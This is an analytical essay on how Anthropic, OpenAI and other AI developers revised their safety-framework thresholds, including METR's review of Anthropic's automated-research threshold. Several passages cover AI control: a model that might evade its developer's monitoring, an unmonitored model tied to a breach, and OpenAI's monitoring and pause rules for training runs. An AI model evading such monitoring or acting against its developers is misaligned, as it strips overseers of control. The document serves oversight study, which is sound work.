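The second case is more relevant to recent models. Anthropic had concluded that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing which hypotheses to pursue. Anthropic relied on that finding for Opus 4.8, which was less capable overall, but was still uncertain how much such a model might speed up weapons development by people who already had expertise. Under the old wording, the answer to that question could have decided whether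 the model met the threshold.

Anthropic argued that its past reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. If so, this shows only that the change did not alter earlier decisions. A reviewer also needs to know whether a later model that falls below the new threshold would have crossed the old one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of the card, makes this point about Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had tested for biological risks only with automated evaluations.

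The point applies even more strongly to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the threshold in June despite thinking that it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The old threshold used the words "significantly help", but it also required the potential for harm far beyond that of COVID-19, so Mythos 5 might have fallen below it too. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new wording changed the result.

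Anthropic's later decisions do not show whether removing the implied pause made it more willing to say a model had crossed the threshold. It also placed Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 below the threshold, when crossing it would have meant wider filters and policy recommendations rather than a halt. The models may have fallen short, or the new wording may have made the threshold harder to cross, offsetting the weaker pressure against declaring a crossing.

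### Telling a good reason from a convenient one

A company benefits from almost any loosening of its own policy, so the benefit alone does not show that its stated reason for the change is false. An outsider can check whether independent evidence supports the reason and whether the reason explains every part of the change. It also helps to know whether the company already had a model that the change would affect.

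Outsiders can check Anthropic's case for replacing fixed tests, because published scores show that models outgrow them. Its case for dropping the sixfold buffer is plausible, but the company decided that the requirement was impractical only after failing to establish the buffer. Its decision to turn the replication threshold into a checkpoint rests on a judgment about how dangerous replication abilities are. Other experts can examine that judgment but cannot confirm it from published test scores.

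The narrower insider standard is harder to assess because Anthropic based the change on its own threat models and made it effective just before it needed to meet the standard. To judge whether the change was made for security or convenience, a reviewer would need to know when Anthropic first proposed it and whether the company's controls met the old version. Both facts are in the company's records, which a reviewer could examine in confidence.

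Anthropic was open about its reasons for removing the implied pause, and Karnofsky says his push for the rewrite dates to February 2025, a year before it took effect. Those reasons are therefore less likely to be a last-minute excuse. But some of the evidence does not fit the change well. To show how hard the safeguards would be to achieve, Anthropic cited a RAND statement that RAND's fifth security level is "currently not possible". However, the security that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations for novel weapons is roughly RAND's fourth level, which that statement does not cover.

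Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online, and by May 2026 its update log offered marked-up copies showing the changes in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It listed none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation, so a reader has to compare the documents to notice that version 3.0 dropped nuclear weapons.

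After changing a threshold, a developer could make the revision easier to judge by assessing the next few models under both the old and new wording. It could also settle the new wording before it has results for those models, much as Hong and colleagues changed a pass mark before they knew which participants had used AI. For Mythos 5, Anthropic would only have had to add its verdict under version 3.1, without publishing any more of its sensitive evidence.

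## How have OpenAI and other developers changed theirs?

OpenAI has revised its framework less often than Anthropic. It published the first version in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework again. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative" and promised to refine them. Other developers also expect to revise their policies, and METR lists plans for updates among the elements the policies share. A revision therefore does not necessarily weaken a framework, and some of OpenAI's changes made its framework stricter.

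### Four levels become two

The 2023 framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards. It could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if those ratings were high or lower.

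If a model rated high for hacking, OpenAI could train it to refuse dangerous requests, run the same tests again, and release it if it then rated medium. A reviewer with access to both versions could have repeated the tests and compared the results with the same written definitions.

Version 2 has only two levels, High and Critical, and both describe what the model can do without safeguards. In place of the second rating, OpenAI judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. This is mostly fair, since no rule depended on the difference between Low and Medium. But outsiders could have used the lower levels to see that a model was getting closer to High. The Medium level for cybersecurity included a numerical threshold, a more than twofold time saving on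 key hacking tasks, which a reviewer could have measured in a trial.

Replacing the second rating also made technical sense, because repeating a capability test reveals little about safeguards that work outside the model, such as monitoring accounts or limiting who gets access. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer thinking in version 2 about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it criticized the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

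OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the new requirements as stronger. Version 2 does call for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for how well it must work. But OpenAI chooses those thresholds for each release, so a reviewer would need to know when it set them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI would have needed to show that Astra with its safeguards rated no higher than medium. The ordinary version might have passed, since it rarely built a demonstration attack on request. The version for approved defenders usually did build one, but the 2023 framework allowed OpenAI to count restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard. The old rules might not have stopped the release, but a reviewer would have had a more definite question to answer than under the new ones.

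### Thresholds that became easier or harder to cross

OpenAI also reworded the levels that it kept. The table compares some of the old and new definitions.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, cybersecurity | Build working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Build them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to cross |
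| High, biology and chemistry | Help people with basic training make a weapon, or help an expert develop a new threat | Help people with a basic technical background make a known threat | Harder to cross |
| Critical, biology and chemistry | Among other routes, help anyone at all make a known weapon | No equivalent route | Harder to cross |
| Critical, autonomy (now self-improvement) | Survive and replicate, escape from OpenAI's systems, or do AI research without people | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or speed up progress fivefold for several months | Harder to cross |

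The change to the cybersecurity threshold mattered within a year and a half. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat a browser and an operating system, which falls far short of the "all software projects" in the old wording. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to rely on the other, unchanged route to Critical, which is devising new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The explanation beside the new threshold still refers to attacks on "all software", so someone could cite it to argue for a strict reading.

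OpenAI's biology thresholds no longer cover some new threats. In 2023, OpenAI rated a model High if it enabled an expert to create even a weak new threat, which it treated as an early sign of catastrophic ones. In version 2, the High level covers only known threats, and the Critical level covers new ones only if they are "highly dangerous". A model that helped an expert create a moderately dangerous new pathogen would not meet either definition by that fact alone. A model that enabled people with no training to make a known weapon would also drop from Critical to High, so OpenAI would no longer have to halt its development.

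Version 2 also made the biology threshold more precise by having OpenAI compare a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model could look harmless next to the previous one, even if together they had made weapons far easier to build.

OpenAI considered the threat models for autonomous replication too immature, so it moved replication to a new list of "research categories", which are risks it studies without setting High and Critical levels. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there too, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and because builders face physical barriers such as the need to obtain fissile material. Anthropic dropped the same weapons from its thresholds ten months later without giving an explanation.

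OpenAI tightened its rules for models that might act against its wishes. The 2023 framework addressed this in one sentence, which required dependable evidence that a critical model would not start critical-level tasks uninstructed. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI reasoned that such a model might evade the company's monitoring and so weaken its control of every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this focus on internal use "much better", but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate.

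### Persuasion leaves the framework

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model rated high for persuasion if its content was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI warned that a high-rated model could dramatically affect elections. In one of the framework's two worked examples, a newly trained model rates high for persuasion, and OpenAI withholds it until safeguards lower the rating to medium.

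Version 2 has no persuasion threshold. OpenAI argued that the risk from persuasion does not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with ordinary AI-written propaganda, but not that it could cope with a model at the old critical level for persuasion. He also put the argument to o3, an OpenAI model, and got the reply that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing", along with a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

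OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion is reasonable at the high level, because a manipulated election need not cause deaths or economic damage on the scale that OpenAI counts as severe harm. The case is much weaker at the critical level, because a model able to talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably persuade people to start a war or let outsiders into a laboratory. OpenAI could have dropped the high level and kept the critical one. It has since included a tier for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance.

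### The competitor clause

Version 2 introduced a clause for cases in which another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself for that risk. OpenAI attached three conditions:

- It must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
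- It must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It must still protect "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence that it does.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less if attackers can use a competitor's model. The last condition is supposed to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety", but it lets OpenAI's standards fall with those of the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If another company then released a model that blocked 20%, OpenAI could drop to 30%.

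The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself and does not define "meaningfully". If several companies reason this way, each could make a small adjustment that seems harmless on its own.

Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment, but another passage of version 2 may let competitors' releases influence a decision without an announcement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The passage does not repeat the three conditions. A competitor's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept safeguards it would otherwise have found insufficient, and OpenAI might not regard this as an adjustment. A reviewer would want to know how much weight the group gave this factor and whether it would have approved the release without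 it.

### Outside audits become optional

In 2023 OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its evaluations and safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The company controlled how often the audits took place, which weakened the promise. One of the worked examples also included the caveat "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

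Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of safeguards. External testing has not ended, since the security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking abilities for OpenAI. But version 2 no longer contains a general promise of an audit that a reviewer could cite.

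OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. The 2023 framework called for evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 mainly requires tests before a deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold. OpenAI tests a model earlier, during development, if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The new approach saves effort on models that are clearly weak, but it depends on OpenAI's forecasts, whereas an auditor could have used training records to check compliance with the doubling rule.

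The 2023 framework required staff who proposed a revision to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. If OpenAI followed this procedure in 2025, it has a record of the arguments against removing the persuasion category and loosening the biology thresholds. It could show that record in confidence to a reviewer examining these changes.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

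When OpenAI published version 2, it had no models at the Critical level and wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after disclosing that Astra might be Critical, but the existing framework still applied two weeks later, when OpenAI gave Astra that rating.

Axios reported that most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical levels it described. In its announcement, OpenAI put more emphasis on the dangers of training and testing models inside the company and called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

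That breach showed that a rule covering only the models a developer expects to be dangerous will miss the ones it underestimates. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Better capability tests might still not have prevented the breach.

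OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involves tools and uses models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the monitored models.

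An auditor could check these rules with much less interpretation than "sufficiently minimize" requires, though the rules do not define an acceptable risk. For each serious alert, the auditor would measure how long staff took to clear it or pause the work. The auditor would also need to look for incidents the detectors missed.

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its thresholds yet. On September 28, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI considers the rigor of aviation or nuclear safety cases hard to match for AI. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, still uses the High and Critical levels for the same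 three risks as version 2.

The GPT-6.2 release also showed the effect of an earlier change to OpenAI's safeguard requirements. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model at the High level for self-improvement. The 2023 rules barred OpenAI from releasing a model rated high for autonomy unless safeguards brought the rating down to medium. The table of safeguards in version 2 lists only security controls for High self-improvement. OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not expect the added measures to be enough "if it mattered most".

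On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards for the industry. In a commentary with the same title, the education writer Downes (2026) quotes its principle that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond "successive capability thresholds". Downes reports that OpenAI mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress, and thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That may be too harsh for a first proposal. But a threshold based on perplexity would have the same problem as xAI's old benchmark limits, because reviewers could measure it fairly consistently without learning whether a model can help build a weapon.

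### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind added lower, "tracked" levels in April 2026, a year after OpenAI removed its own lower levels. The tracked level for weapons could give outsiders an earlier warning than the critical level, but reviewers must now also interpret the term "material risk". Google DeepMind also has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, a risk similar to one that OpenAI decided was unsuitable for its framework.

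xAI went from numbers to judgment in June 2026, when it dropped its limits on restricted answers and dishonesty. Those limits were poor measures of catastrophic risk, so dropping them could improve xAI's decisions. But without a published number, outsiders will find it much harder to catch an exception like the one xAI made for Grok Code Fast 1. xAI could have kept the limits as minimum conditions and added its judgment on top.

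Developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly inspired the five criteria it uses to choose which risks to track, which it also cited when it removed persuasion from the list. It also notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Borrowing can spread good practices, but a reviewer should not count agreement between two frameworks as independent support for a rule if one company adapted it from the other.

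### The main changes

| Developer and date | Change | Kind | Stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removed the low and medium levels | Wording | Its work did not depend on them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Replaced the medium limit for release with "sufficiently minimize" | Consequence | To clarify how abilities, risks and safeguards relate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removed persuasion | Wording, looser | It does not fit the criteria and needs solutions across society |
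| OpenAI, April 2025 | Moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research | Wording, looser | Full study requires classified information |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lowered the Critical level for cybersecurity from "all" software to "many" systems | Wording, stricter | To relate thresholds to the underlying risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of High cybersecurity models | Consequence, stricter | Such models could get around its controls |
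| OpenAI, April 2025 | Added the competitor clause | Consequence, looser | Competitors' releases can limit what its safeguards achieve |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Announced another rewrite | Not yet clear | Internal development has become riskier |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Added tracked levels | Wording, stricter | To cover significant but less than severe risks |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dropped both numerical limits | Test, looser | To weigh benchmarks together with other evidence |

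## What happened when an outside reviewer checked a threshold?

Most outside critics of thresholds have had only the developer's published evidence, but in 2026 METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On November 5 METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of its thresholds. Five days later Anthropic disclosed, on different grounds, that it had met that threshold.

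The threshold concerns automated AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, AI capabilities could grow faster than people can test them and prepare safeguards. Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on phrases such as "significantly help", while this one specifies a doubling of the pace of progress, so it might seem easier to check.

### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

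| Version | What meets the threshold | What a reviewer would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Higher level: it dramatically speeds up effective scaling. | Whether a model can do one junior employee's job |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. | How fast AI progressed then and how fast it progresses now |
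| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but "progress" clearly means AI capabilities overall. | The same, leaving aside how productive researchers are |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. | How fast AI would progress without AI's help, and what caused any speedup |

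The first test resembles a hiring decision, and two managers could easily disagree about whether a model is ready for the job. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced the test two weeks later, and being able to replace only junior researchers is no longer enough for a model to meet the threshold. The company had been considering a rewrite for a year, so the timing does not show that it changed the test to avoid an awkward answer.

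Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions for the second route in version 3.4:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
- It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without them.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computation.
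- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Each condition closes a loophole or prevents a false alarm, but it also gives a reviewer one more thing to estimate. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Why doubled productivity is a different test

The policy's example of doubled progress uses effective scale, which counts larger training runs and better algorithms together. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold a year, progress has doubled when the company gets two years of growth, 9 × 9 = 81-fold, in one year. Doubling the yearly figure to 18-fold would fall far short, because growth compounds.

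Doubling each researcher's productivity would have a much smaller effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and the policy's numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose the normal 9-fold growth consists of a 3-fold increase in training computation and a 3-fold gain from better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to supply the rest of the 81-fold growth:

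- 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold a year from algorithms
- 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one

Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiment computation matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling the pace would take nine times as much labor. Doubling labor would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4, and effective scale would grow about 14-fold a year, which is only 1.2 times the normal pace.

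Cotra's own range for the required increase in labor is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 once researchers have used up the easier ideas. These figures depend heavily on the assumed weights, but it is hard to dispute that a developer could double its researchers' productivity and remain well below the threshold.

Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1, after readers pointed out that the wording of 3.0 could mean either kind of doubling. It called the change minor, and "two years of AI progress" does refer more naturally to AI than to the people who build it. But the distinction mattered, because Anthropic's staff were already reporting that AI had more than doubled their productivity.

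Progress also does not count if AI only keeps its pace constant. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress would fall to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than its fastest pace in the past, so Anthropic has not met the threshold. This is sensible if the worry is that progress will outrun people's ability to respond, but it also means that AI could be doing half of the useful research without the threshold being met.

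### Surveys, code and saturated tests

Anthropic has relied on several kinds of evidence about automated research, and staff surveys are the weakest. A LessWrong discussion, *wunan's shortform*, cites an earlier system card in which heavy users of the model reported a median twofold productivity gain and a mean of more than threefold. One commenter did not believe the figures, because a METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. The reported gain for Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the model was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

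METR had already criticized a survey of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

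METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case.

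Employees' code output is easier to count than their productivity, but it is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated that the increase would still imply more than a doubling of researchers' output if each line was as good as before 2025. But the calculation concerns productivity, which version 3.1 had excluded.

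A more relevant measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version and tracks how fast its best models' scores rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times. Most of that range is above 2, but the index cannot show whether AI caused the speedup. The post suggests that Mythos Preview may have used an unusually large amount of computation, and that Anthropic may optimize for the benchmarks it uses internally.

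By June, capability tests were no longer much help. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment is relevant to the first route to the threshold, replacing all the researchers, but provides little evidence about whether progress has doubled.

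### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July and listed the new threshold among the changes since the previous report. A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" with less confidence than before because models had outgrown its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software.

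In the public report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, though it believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

Anthropic was less sure in a fuller version of the report, which it shared privately with METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The public version did not show how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

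### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

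The evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. These mattered because a model can help with research inside a company long before the public hears of it. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR explains in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Those terms were better than the ones for a smaller review two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,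 2026). Those reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which presented its wider findings and was published alongside the review. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the problem worse, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

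### Roughly twice as fast

METR mainly asked how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025. To answer this, it combined the capability index with interviews and evidence it could not publish.

| Quantity | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier pace | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
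| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Many of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
| Growth when METR included all developers' models | 1.4 times | Two competing explanations |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR's own subjective judgment |

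Most of the METR team, but not all, agreed with the overall estimate. The 95% interval for the index covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. In the policy's example, a pace of 1.5 times normal would mean 27-fold growth a year and 2.8 times would mean about 470-fold, while the threshold is 81-fold. Nobody can yet measure progress nearly as precisely as the policy states its threshold.

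The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how well the results apply to more complex work.

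Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. An observer who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but much less certain about the role of AI. It thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and could now try many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times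 faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate is roughly what Cotra's model would predict if AI had doubled the pace of progress, but earlier surveys were poor enough that the match could be a coincidence.

### Low risk, but possibly over the threshold

METR's review of the Risk Report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, not those it had in October. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but wrote that "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth a year, compared with 81-fold at an acceleration of 2. METR thought that the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have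 been more informative than "less than 2".

METR mainly disputed Anthropic's confidence. It did not find that Anthropic had definitely crossed the threshold, and Zinner points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not done so by July. METR could dispute Anthropic's confidence only because it had read both the public and private versions of the report. Testing the released models could not have revealed that Anthropic was less certain in the private one.

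Access could not settle what the threshold means, however. Consider METR's central estimates for October. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one:

- increase in pace: 2 − 1 = 1
- part due to AI: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- pace without AI: 2 − 0.8 = 1.2
- speedup compared with a world without AI: 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Two readers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A strict reader could conclude that it had not, because progress was only 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Another could conclude that it had, because progress had doubled compared with the past and AI was a substantial cause, as the policy requires. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the policy roughly the second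 way and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

They could also choose different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with the 19 months before October 2025. Version 3.0 had used 2018 to 2024, and version 3.4 uses the fastest sustained period without much help from AI. If hiring and other ordinary causes sped up progress in late 2025, someone could argue that this faster pace should be the baseline. With that baseline, the same scores would show a smaller acceleration.

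METR could agree with Anthropic about the risk without settling any of this, because the threshold is an early warning based on how fast capabilities are growing. The risk also depends on what the models can already do, whether they would act harmfully and how well the company controls them. A developer could double its pace while its models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, or progress slowly when it already had a very dangerous model.

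A reviewer can therefore use the threshold to judge when Anthropic should take more precautions, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some readers might have mistaken "plausibly crossed" for a finding of danger if Anthropic had asked METR only about the threshold. If the question had been only about risk, METR would have answered "low", and nobody outside would have learned that the warning might be overdue.

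### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic disclosed its own determination in an unusual place, the document describing its business and risks that it had to file with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from October 26. Zinner compared its passage on the threshold with those in the next two versions.

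| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| November 2 | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| November 10 | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". |

Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the same version, the company removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

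The day before that filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote there that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not think the model was close to replacing all of the company's researchers. As Zinner notes, the system card and the filing are compatible. The card concerns one model, while the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go, and the policy allows a determination based on either observation or expectation. But anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

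Relying on expectations is reasonable for an early warning. A benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research behind it has been done, so a company that waits for the trend will act late. But expectations are much harder for an outsider to check. METR could recalculate the 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, but forecasts for future models were among the evidence it could not publish. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

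### What the determination triggered

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to have what it calls "eyes on everything", meaning it will record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all participants in its bug-bounty programs combined. It should report its progress in risk reports that outsiders review. Its stricter recommendations are for the industry as a whole. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of the determination.

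The determination is relevant to Anthropic's remaining promise to delay development, but that promise applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor is close. A week after the determination, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. The two companies' thresholds differ, but with OpenAI so close, Anthropic would struggle to produce that evidence.

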